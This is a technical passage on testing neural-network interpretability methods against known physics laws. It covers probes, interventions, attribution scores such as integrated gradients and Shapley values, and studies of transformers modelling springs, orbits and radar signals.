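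The unused direction doesn't even have to contain real information. Emneby and colleagues divide the activations into principal components, which are directions whose values are uncorrelated with one another. For n rows, the probe's weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero, so a component with a tiny variance can get a huge weight from a chance covariance with the target. With 10,000 rows and a target with a standard deviation of 1, an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.01. If its standard deviation is 0.001, the weight is about 10. Both components shift the prediction by only about 0.01, so R² hardly changes, but the one with the smaller standard deviation can dominate the direction the researcher uses for the intervention.

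Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first was a small transformer that predicts symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. The correct prediction depends on how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far, so they could calculate the right output after any change to these probabilities. The second was the language model Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. Here they swapped a direction's value between two people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that of the person the value came from.

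They compared both probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimizing directly for a successful interchange. Both errors in the table are mean squared errors. Probe error measures how well a linear readout predicts the quantity, and intervention error measures how far the network's output is from the correct one after the change.

| Network and method | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction |
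|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, ordinary | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The ordinary probe had the lowest probe error on both networks and the highest intervention error. On Llama-2-7B, intervening with it gave the same error as making no change. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the DAS direction (85° on Llama-2-7B and 90° on the small transformer). The ridge direction was 26° and 29° from the DAS direction, respectively.

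Emneby and colleagues measured each component's causal operativity, the average change in output when they swap its value between two inputs. They call a component dead weight if the probe gives it a large weight but its operativity is close to zero. In the small transformer, one dead-weight component accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

A combination of such components might affect the output even if none does so alone. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran DAS on only the 100 components with the largest weights in the Llama-2-7B probe, which made up about 35% of the squared weight. They found no direction within these components that changed the output much.

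Testing on new data exposed the problem with the probe in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer. The Llama-2-7B probe was fitted to 4,096 activations from each of 8,000 prompts, enough to explain about half the variance of a shuffled target. In a separate test on held-out prompts, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In the small transformer, the ordinary probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but changing the activations along the ordinary probe's direction had almost no effect.

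The advantage of ridge regression depends on choosing λ well. Emneby and colleagues chose the value with the lowest intervention error, which required knowing the correct output after a change. They also used the same data to choose λ and to evaluate it. Even then, the ridge probe only halved the intervention error on Llama-2-7B. A researcher using an F = ma task can compute the correct output from the law and set aside separate pairs of runs for choosing λ.

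Two other studies found readable directions with little effect, though neither used a product law. Modgil found a direction in a fluid-flow network that predicted the relative sizes of the swirls almost perfectly, but pushing the activations along it changed nothing. This result was exploratory and not part of his pre-registered tests. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing the directions found by linear probes had weak effects, similar to those of random controls.

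### Interventions that create unnatural states

An intervention can also mislead, because it may put the network in a state that no input produces. Suppose a layer stores both the mass and the computed force. After the researcher replaces the mass in the base run, the layer holds a mass of 5, a force of 6 and traces of an acceleration of 3, although that mass and acceleration would give a force of 15.

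The network can then give the right answer for the wrong reason. Let the accelerations range from 1 to 5 and the masses be positive, so the force is never smaller than the mass. Suppose the rest of the network computes

output = F + ReLU(m − F).

The second term is zero for every natural input, so the network copies the stored force. In a base run with mass 2 and acceleration 1, replacing the stored mass with 5 changes the output from 2 to 2 + 3 = 5, as the law predicts. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network multiplies this stored mass by the acceleration. The base run with mass 2 and acceleration 3 reveals the mistake, because the same replacement leaves the output at 6, while the law predicts 15.

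Grant and colleagues call a pathway hidden if it is inactive on natural inputs and affects the output only after an intervention. They prove that exchanging individual activations between runs will eventually create unnatural combinations for almost any shape of natural data. They also found that three common methods, including DAS, produce unnatural activations. Many of these activations are harmless because their difference from natural ones does not affect later layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed earlier that a patch can appear to work through a direction with no connection to the output. That direction distinguishes the inputs, and the patch changes the output by moving activations along a mixture of it and a normally inactive direction.

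*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers can detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. On a task about pronouns, successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to look more natural at the point of intervention than genuine successes did. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes from distributed alignment search (DAS) on this task relied on those pathways.

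In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions seemed to rely on units outside their normal range. But this check misses hidden pathways whose individual units stay within that range. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of cases, so the 0.8% figure doesn't show that these pathways are rare.

Using a source run that differs from the base run only in mass reduces the problem. If the base run has acceleration 3, the researcher can take the mass from a run with mass 5 and acceleration 3 instead of one with mass 5 and acceleration 4. The copied activations then don't introduce a different acceleration. In the earlier layer with h₁ = m + a and h₂ = a, copying only h₁ from the unmatched run gives an output of 18. Copying it from the matched run gives 15, the correct force for mass 5 and acceleration 3.

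Matching also makes the size of the effect easier to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patch's measured effect can include an interaction between the patched part and the rest of the network. For F = ma, putting a mass of 5 into the base run raises the force by 9, from 6 to 15. Putting a mass of 2 into the source run lowers it by 12, from 20 to 8. Both results are correct, but the effects differ in size by 3 because the acceleration is 3 in the base run and 4 in the source run. With a matched donor, whose acceleration is also 3, the size of the effect is 9 in both directions.

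A source run that differs from the original only in mass can't show that the researcher has isolated the mass. If the original has mass 2 and acceleration 3, and the source has mass 5 and acceleration 3, copying the mass, the force or the entire layer changes the output from 6 to 15. The researcher also needs a source with the same mass as the original and a different acceleration, such as mass 2 and acceleration 4. Copying the mass from that source should leave the output at 6. Darade and Thorat used sources that changed one input at a time in this way. Repeating the test at several accelerations then shows whether the effect of the mass grows with the acceleration, as the law requires.

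Even with a matched donor, a mismatch can remain, because replacing only the mass leaves a stored force of 6 unchanged. Smaller changes help by keeping the layer close to its natural state. For example, with an acceleration of 3, replacing a mass of 2 with 2.1 should change the predicted force from 6 to 6.3.

Grant and colleagues compare patched activations with an average of natural ones that have the intended values. The F = ma task allows a more direct check, because the researcher can run the network on mass 5 and acceleration 3 and compare its later activations with those of the patched run. For the hidden pathway above, with base run (2, 1), the matching natural run is (5, 1). Both runs output 5, but ReLU(m − F) is 3 in the patched run and 0 in the natural one.

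## Testing scores that divide credit between mass and acceleration

Unlike probes, attribution methods usually score the inputs without examining the hidden layers. For a mass of 3 and an acceleration of 2, common methods divide credit for the force of 6 differently, even when the network computes F = ma perfectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a product of two inputs to show that methods can give different scores without any of them being wrong.

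### Two scores of 6 or two scores of 3

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the output's slope with respect to that input. The slope for mass is the acceleration and the slope for acceleration is the mass, so the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6. They add up to 12, twice the force of 6.

Removal, or occlusion, replaces one input with a reference value (the baseline) and measures how much the output falls. With a baseline of zero, the score for mass is f(3, 2) − f(0, 2) = 6, and the score for acceleration is f(3, 2) − f(3, 0) = 6. Setting either input to zero makes the force zero, so the two scores add up to 12, twice the actual force. The scores match those from gradient times input because force is a linear function of each input when the other is fixed.

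*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the slopes along the way. Starting from zero, the inputs at a fraction t of the way are 3t and 2t, so the slope for mass is 2t and the slope for acceleration is 3t. The scores are

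mass: 3 × ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 3

acceleration: 2 × ∫₀¹ 3t dt = 3.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To compute them for a model's inputs, the researcher switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. With a zero baseline, switching the mass first changes nothing because the acceleration is still zero, while switching it second raises the force from 0 to 6. The mass gets the average of the two changes, 3, and so does the acceleration.

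### A baseline of mass 1 and acceleration 1

If the baseline is a mass of 1 and an acceleration of 1, the force there is 1, so there is a change of 5 to explain. Removal gives the mass 6 − 1 × 2 = 4 and the acceleration 6 − 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to 7. Shapley values average the two possible orders:

| Order | Credit to mass | Credit to acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Mass first | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
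| Acceleration first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

These do add up to 5. Integrated gradients gives the same result. Along the line, the acceleration averages 1.5 and the mass rises by 2, so the mass gets 3. The mass averages 2 and the acceleration rises by 1, so the acceleration gets 2. For any baseline (m′, a′), both methods give

mass: (m − m′)(a + a′)/2

acceleration: (a − a′)(m + m′)/2.

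A different baseline can change a score's sign. A mass of 6 and an acceleration of 1 also produce a force of 6, so with that baseline the scores have to add up to zero. The mass gets −4.5 because it is lower than in the baseline, and the acceleration gets 4.5 because it is higher.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* points out that if the output at the baseline is near zero, researchers can read the scores as dividing up the output. For F = ma, many baselines meet this condition, since the force is zero whenever either input is. With a mass of 3 and an acceleration of 2, integrated gradients gives each input 3 from the baseline (0, 0), but it gives all 6 to acceleration from (3, 0) and all 6 to mass from (0, 2).

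Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently for the same formula. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) tests them on x₁x₂² + x₃, moving all three inputs from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, which follows the straight line between those points, gives x₁ a third of the interaction between x₁ and x₂, and x₂ two thirds. The equal-split Shapley method gives each a half. *Aumann-SHAP* treats the first division as the ground truth and the second as biased. For kinetic energy, mv²/2, with a zero baseline, integrated gradients likewise gives the mass a third of the energy, while Shapley values give it half. The formula for kinetic energy doesn't determine which division is correct.

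### The interaction between mass and acceleration

The pairwise interaction is the part of the change that neither input produces alone:

f(m, a) − f(m, a′) − f(m′, a) + f(m′, a′) = (m − m′)(a − a′).

For mass 3 and acceleration 2, with a baseline of (1, 1), the interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Changing only the mass adds 2 to the force and changing only the acceleration adds 1, so the interaction supplies the remaining 2 of the total change of 5. Removal includes the interaction in both scores, so they add up to 7. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two inputs.

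The interaction shrinks toward zero near the baseline. When mass and acceleration are both 1.1, the force is 0.21 above its baseline value, and the interaction accounts for only 0.01 of that. When both are 1.01, the change is 0.0201 and the interaction is 0.0001. At (3, 1), the interaction is exactly zero because the acceleration equals its baseline value. A method that reports almost no interaction at these points is correct, but that result doesn't show that the network adds its inputs.

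The sign of the interaction can also mislead. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which a positive interaction means that two inputs complement each other and a negative one means that they are redundant. For F = ma, the sign depends only on whether each input is above or below its baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), the interaction is 2 for mass 3 and acceleration 2, but −1 for mass 3 and acceleration 0.5, although the network multiplies the two inputs in both cases.

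Researchers often average the scores over many baselines from a background data set. If mass and acceleration are independent in that data set, their averages replace m′ and a′ in the formulas above. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) extends the calculation to models that are sums of products. It computes the Shapley values for each product and each background row separately, then combines them.

### Errors and answers to different questions

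The law determines the force for every mass and acceleration, so it also determines the correct scores for a given method and baseline. When the force is 6, integrated gradients with a zero baseline must give mass and acceleration 3 each. Scores of 4 and 2 would be wrong, even though they also add up to 6. Removal gives each input a score of 6, but this doesn't conflict with the integrated gradients scores, because removal measures how much force would disappear without each input, while integrated gradients divides the force between them.

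Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, path and definition of a missing input. They count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or claims the scores are the only correct ones. Before reporting a real disagreement, they would check that both methods explain the same output, compare their baselines, and measure each method's approximation error.

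Software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum over K steps, and the resulting error is easy to calculate. If the software uses the slope at the end of each step, the mass score with a zero baseline is 3(K + 1)/K. This is 6 for one step, the same as gradient times input, and 3.15 for 20 steps. It is 3.01 for 300 steps, the upper end of the range that Sarpong and Commey describe as typical. Using the slope in the middle of each step gives exactly 3 for any K, because the slopes of m × a change linearly along the path.

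Researchers can also misread a correct score as the effect of a one-unit increase. With a baseline of (1, 1), the mass gets a Shapley value of 3, but one more unit of mass adds only 2 to the force. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have made this mistake.

An input that never affects the force, such as the object's colour, should score zero whatever the baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards through the network, can give such an input a nonzero score under some of its rules.

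When mass and acceleration are correlated, their scores also depend on how the method handles a missing input. Suppose two carts are pushed with a constant force of 6, one with mass 2 and acceleration 3, the other with mass 3 and acceleration 2. A researcher uses both as background data to explain the second cart's force in a network that follows F = ma. Interventional Shapley values replace a missing input with its value from each background row, regardless of the other input. The mass then gets 1.25 and the acceleration gets −1.25. Conditional Shapley values instead use the average output for rows that match the known input. Both scores are then 0, because the force is 6 in every row.

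The interventional scores depend on the network's outputs for (3, 3) and (2, 2), two pairs that never occur in these data. A network trained only on the two carts could output anything for those pairs. If it had learned to output 6 for every input, both methods would give scores of 0.

A zero baseline raises the same problem when the training inputs range from 1 to 5. The ReLU design with thresholds 1/4 apart outputs −1.125 at (0, 0) instead of 0, so its Shapley values are both 3.56 instead of 3. These scores are correct for the network, which departs from the law outside the training range. With a baseline of (1, 1), the same network gets exactly 3 and 2.

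Aldeia and de França tested explanation methods on physics equations by applying each method to both the true equation and the trained model, then comparing the two sets of scores. They compared scores within the same method because scores from different methods don't have the same meaning. They found slopes and SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, the most robust, while integrated gradients was unstable only on tree-based models.

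Their two measures of agreement would miss the error at the zero baseline. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the scores, so 3.56 and 3.56 would match the true scores of 3 and 3 perfectly. The other measure divides the squared error by the spread of the true scores, which is zero here, so the result is undefined. A researcher could instead use the plain difference between the computed and true scores.

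Gradient times input, input removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values use only the network's outputs and gradients, so even correct scores won't show how the network multiplies mass by acceleration.

### Standalone and interaction effects on generated functions

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) reports two effects for each input instead of combining them into one score. The standalone effect is the change in output when only that input switches from its background value to its actual value. The in-context effect is the change when that input switches after all the others, and the difference between the two effects is the interaction. For mass 3 and acceleration 2, with a background row of (1, 1), the mass has a standalone effect of 2, an in-context effect of 4 and an interaction of 2. Oh averages these effects over many background rows.

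Oh tested the method on eight generated functions with eight inputs between 0 and 1. One was a plain sum, and another was x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄. Others included a product with a negative coefficient and a product of three inputs. Oh first applied the method to the true functions, then to models trained on noisy samples from them, which helps separate the method's errors from the models' errors.

The table compares the method with k-SII, a Shapley-based interaction score. If a function has n interacting pairs of inputs, each value is the share of the n highest-scoring pairs that interact.

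| Model | Oh's method | k-SII |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 |

On the true functions, Oh's method found no interaction between inputs that don't interact, and its scores for products correlated at 0.99 with the exact values. It was less accurate than k-SII on all three trained models. Oh attributes most of this gap to functions with several interactions, where sampling noise can hide weak ones, and doesn't claim that the method detects interactions better.

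Oh's main argument is that opposite mechanisms can produce equal interaction values. Suppose two inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each counts as high above 0.5. An OR function outputs 1 if at least one input is high, and an AND function outputs 1 only if both are. For OR with both inputs high, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For AND with only the first input high, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The values match even though either input is enough in the OR case, while in the AND case the low second input prevents the first from having any effect.

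To distinguish such cases, Oh also measures the effect of switching all the other inputs while keeping the input at its background value. If the context weakens an input's effect, Oh labels the input redundant when the other inputs reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise. If the context strengthens the effect, the input is labeled amplified. The remaining labels are standalone, reversed and inactive.

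On trained models, Oh's method correctly labelled 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. A version of k-SII that used only the input's own score and the interaction got none of them right because it had no way to separate the two labels. When Oh applied the same labelling rules to k-SII and included the total score of the other inputs, its overall accuracy was 88% to 91%, compared with 86% to 88% for Oh's method. Shapley-type scores therefore contain the information needed to separate the labels, but not in the interaction value alone.

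Applying Oh's rules to F = ma shows how to read the labels. In the table, the background masses and accelerations are independent, and each is spread evenly between 1 and 5.

| Mass, acceleration | Standalone effect of mass | In-context effect of mass | Interaction | Effect of acceleration alone | Label for mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Amplified |
| 1, 1 | −6 | −2 | 4 | −6 | Redundant |
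| 5, 1 | 6 | 2 | −4 | −6 | Gated |

The first two rows have the same interaction but different labels, as in Oh's argument. The network multiplies mass by acceleration in all three rows. The labels describe how the mass affects the force at a particular point relative to the background data, so a change of label is not evidence that the network has switched to another rule.

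## From one product to motion, orbits and radar

In most physics problems, unlike F = ma, a network receives only positions over time and computes the force as an intermediate step, if at all. Researchers studying particles, orbits and radar signals therefore have more to look for inside the network, but they can infer less from the physical law about what they should find.

### Forces between particles

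SciNet showed that a network could store textbook quantities in its bottleneck. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) went further and extracted force laws from trained networks as formulas.

They used graph networks, which handle objects in pairs. For each pair of particles, a small network called the message function takes the properties of both and produces a list of numbers, the message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a particle. Another small network, the node function, then predicts the particle's acceleration from this total and the particle's own properties. A physicist would similarly work out the force from every other particle, add the forces and divide by the mass. Training only penalises errors in the acceleration, so the messages need not match the forces.

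The data came from simulations of four or eight particles under known forces, in two or three dimensions. Cranmer and colleagues trained the networks in four ways. The standard version had 100 numbers per message, and the bottleneck version had one per dimension. The other two kept 100 numbers but added a penalty for using them, either L1 or KL. Cranmer and colleagues then took the two or three message components that varied most and fitted each to a linear combination of the true force's components. The table gives the R² of these fits for four of the forces in two dimensions, where r is the distance between the particles.

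| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |

The values near zero don't prove that the standard networks lacked the forces. A probe that combined all 100 components might still find them.

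Even a network that predicts acceleration perfectly may mix the components of the force in its messages. Suppose each message is (Fx + Fy, Fx − Fy) instead of (Fx, Fy). Adding the messages from several particles gives the same mixture of the total force, which the node function can undo. The predicted acceleration is the same either way, so training doesn't favor the unmixed version. A nonlinear change would cause errors. If the messages were the squares of the forces, the node function would receive 50 both for forces of 1 and 7 and for forces of 5 and 5, although the total forces are 8 and 10. When the messages have as many numbers as the force has components, they should therefore match the force only up to a linear mixing.

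To get a formula, Cranmer and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the message function. The software, Eureqa, combines arithmetic operations at random and keeps the combinations that fit best, much like natural selection. It returns several formulas of increasing complexity, and Cranmer and colleagues chose the one whose error fell most for the complexity it added. For the springs in two dimensions, they obtained

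0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles in each direction. This is very close to (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The components of the true force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r), so the message contains both, in a ratio of 0.60 to 1.36.

Working on one part of the network at a time also makes the search much shorter. If the message function and the node function each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together requires testing 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately requires testing only two billion formulas.

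For gravity in three dimensions, the formula was

(0.021Δx·m₂ − 0.077Δy·m₂)/r³.

The formula contains m₂, the mass of the particle that exerts the force, but not m₁, the mass of the particle it acts on. Gravitational force is proportional to both masses, so the formula describes a force divided by m₁, which is an acceleration. The message function receives both masses and can do the division itself, so a network can predict these accelerations correctly without a separate step that divides force by mass.

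The extraction sometimes failed, especially when the messages were not compact. Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known law, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. Their formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In a separate test, they left the densest regions out of the training data. In those regions, the network's error was 0.142, while the extracted formula's error was 0.089. Good predictions were the only evidence for this formula, because nobody knew the correct one.

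Unlike the single-product task, the particle task lets researchers test whether a method can find a force that the network never received or had to output. But they can check the force only up to a linear transformation. They also designed the network to compute pairwise messages and add them up, so the results don't show that an ordinary network would divide the problem the same way.

### Three ways to follow a mass on a spring

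*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) studied ordinary transformers, which have no component designed to represent a force. The main task was the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass bouncing on a spring. The spring's force is proportional to the displacement x, so F = ma gives an acceleration of −ω₀²x, where ω₀ determines how fast the mass oscillates. Friction adds a term −2γv, where v is the velocity and γ sets the strength of the friction. The transformer received positions and velocities at equally spaced times and had to predict the next pair. Both ω₀ and the time step Δt varied between sequences, so the transformer had to infer their effect on the motion from the earlier points.

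Without friction, the exact next position is

x cos(ω₀Δt) + (v/ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt),

and a similar formula gives the next velocity. The four coefficients in these two formulas form a table called the matrix exponential, written e^(AΔt), where A is the table of coefficients in the equation of motion. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with two approximations. A Taylor expansion replaces the sine and cosine with the first few terms of a series. A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several earlier times.

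The approximations work only for short time steps. If ω₀ = 1 and a mass starts at rest at position 1, its exact position after a time of 0.1 is 0.995, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power also gives 0.995. After a time of 3, the exact position is −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5. The time steps in the data went up to a full oscillation, 6.28 in this example, so the approximations would fail on many sequences.

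Each method requires the network to compute a different intermediate quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues first studied a simpler rule, y = wx, to decide when such a quantity counts as evidence for a method. They gave the network several pairs of x and y with the same w, and it had to predict y for a new x. If x is the acceleration and y is the force, this is the F = ma task with a hidden mass. The network could divide an earlier force by its acceleration to get the mass, then multiply the mass by the new acceleration. It could also divide the new acceleration by the old one and multiply the old force by the result, which gives the same answer without computing the mass.

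They settled on four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

- A probe can read the method's intermediate quantity from the activations.
- Networks that encode the quantity better also make better predictions.
- The quantity explains most of the variance in the activations at some point in the network.
- Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

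For the last two, they used a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the quantity. On y = wx, they replaced activations with the reverse probe's predictions for w = 0.5. Of 25 networks of different sizes, four then behaved as if w were 0.5, five did so partly and 16 did not. In the networks that seemed to encode w², the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.

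The table gives the results for the oscillator without friction, again for 25 networks.

| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Intervention success | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

In the intervention, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the network's activations with those the reverse probe predicted from one method's intermediate quantity. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted the motion better than guessing, and the lowest errors were about ten times smaller than with the other methods. They also changed the time step or the frequency used to calculate the quantity, and checked whether the network predicted the motion for the new value. The matrix exponential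 again worked best.

The probes for the other two methods may have succeeded only because their quantities are related to the matrix exponential. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. These probes scored about as well on the artificial activations as on activations from the real networks.

Beating a guess is a low bar, and the three methods don't exhaust the possibilities. Without friction, the next position is also exactly

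2 cos(ω₀Δt) × current position − previous position.

A network could use this formula without computing the whole matrix exponential. But cos(ω₀Δt) is one of the matrix's entries, so a probe for the matrix would still partly succeed. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the networks might combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

With friction, the evidence was much weaker. The best probe for the matrix exponential reached an R² of 0.54, and the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore caution against generalising from the frictionless case. The oscillator has an advantage over a single product because some candidate methods fail on part of the data, so accuracy alone is evidence against them. However, the comparison can only identify the best method among those the researchers listed.

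### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws of gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

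Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already relied on Newtonian quantities should learn this from few examples. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula linking the predicted forces to the two masses and the distance r. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For comparison, they trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression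 recovered the correct law from that model's predictions every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the formulas probably mean little. Three of the five don't contain the distance, and none contains both masses and the distance. The expression cos(cos(2.19m₁)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, so it varies by less than a factor of two whatever the mass. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find, even when no simple formula fits well. A more cautious conclusion is that the predicted forces did not follow any simple law of mass and distance.

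The test also asks for something that an orbit barely reveals. For a planet of mass m and a sun of mass M, Newton's laws give

m × a = G × M × m / r²,

where G is a constant. The planet's mass cancels, so its motion shows the acceleration but says almost nothing about the force. A model that understood the motion perfectly would still have to guess the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. This could explain errors in how the force depends on the masses, but not why the distance is missing from three of the formulas.

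Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the force. They made 100 small data sets and fine-tuned the model on each. The target in each data set was a different linear function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. If the model relied on these quantities, it should have treated orbits in similar states alike, but often it did not. They call this test an inductive bias probe. It measures how a model learns new tasks, whereas a linear probe is trained on the model's activations.

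Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest one reason for such failures. When they fine-tuned models to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the same legal next moves as the real one. The models seemed to keep only the information needed to predict a legal move. An orbit model may likewise keep only the information needed to predict the next position.

### Forces from two points, ellipses from a hundred

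Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit model failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial list of numbers, called an embedding. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those of distant bins. In the trained model, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could read a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a model without an accurate map of positions can't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on 1/r².

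The orbit model did predict positions almost perfectly, so it may have stored the map in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Liu and colleagues mention. They also tested the effect of the bins on a simpler task with sine waves. The share of variance that the probe failed to explain grew as the number of bins to the power 1.33 and fell as the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the bins multiplies this share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2.

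Using plain coordinates avoids the problem, but small errors build up when the model predicts many steps in a row. Liu and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding noise to the earlier positions during training. With the right amount of noise, models with plain coordinates predicted more accurately than models with bins at every data size tested.

Whether a probe found forces or ellipses depended on how many earlier points the model could see.

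| Visible points | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two recent positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's position and approximate velocity. With 100 points, a model can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. Liu and colleagues probed for the ellipse's two axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. The models that saw more points predicted the orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

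The high R² for the force is weaker evidence than it looks. When the time step is short, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The acceleration is therefore close to a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. If an accurate two-point model keeps its inputs alongside its prediction, a linear probe can find the components of the acceleration whether or not the model computed them as a separate step. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes and did not intervene on the force. Their results don't show whether a two-point model would recover the law of gravity in the fine-tuning test.

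The simulated planets had no masses of their own, and the sun's pull at a given distance was the same in every orbit. The "force" is therefore an acceleration that depends only on the planet's position, so the task no longer involves multiplying mass by acceleration.

Ellipses describe these orbits exactly, and a researcher can calculate the forces from them, so a model that fits ellipses isn't wrong either. A model based on ellipses and one based on forces would differ if, for example, a second large planet disturbed the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that the model based on forces would work better in such unfamiliar situations. In the F = ma task, the known law at least determines the quantity that the network has to output, whereas with orbits researchers first have to decide whether a network that has learned Kepler's description instead of Newton's has passed.

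### Radar and the range of a law

Chen and colleagues count both orbit studies among the work that leaves open whether a mechanism operates over the whole range in which a law holds. They tested this on a transformer trained on measured data. It receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the radar signal as a spectrum, the power at each frequency. The signal should obey the Doppler law,

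f = 2v/λ,

where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 cm, for example, a speed of 1 m/s shifts the frequency by 40 Hz. Neither v nor f appears in the training data, so the network would have to work out the speed from changes in position.

The law and the network use different inputs and outputs, so Chen and colleagues connect them with two bridges. The input bridge calculates each marker's distance from the radar and turns the changes in distance into speeds. The output bridge reduces the results of both the law and the network to one average frequency each. The network's average is the mean frequency of its predicted spectrum, weighted by power, and the law's is the mean over the markers, weighted by the approximate surface area of each body part.

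Chen and colleagues then multiplied the motion towards or away from the radar by a factor α and left the sideways motion unchanged. With α = 0.3 the person approaches at 30% of the original speed, and with α = −1 the person moves away instead. The average frequency should change by the same factor. For each α, they fitted a slope between the network's original and new frequencies across many short stretches of the recording, and did the same for the law. The consistency score is

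1 − (sum of squared differences between the two slopes) / (sum of squared deviations of the law's slopes from their mean).

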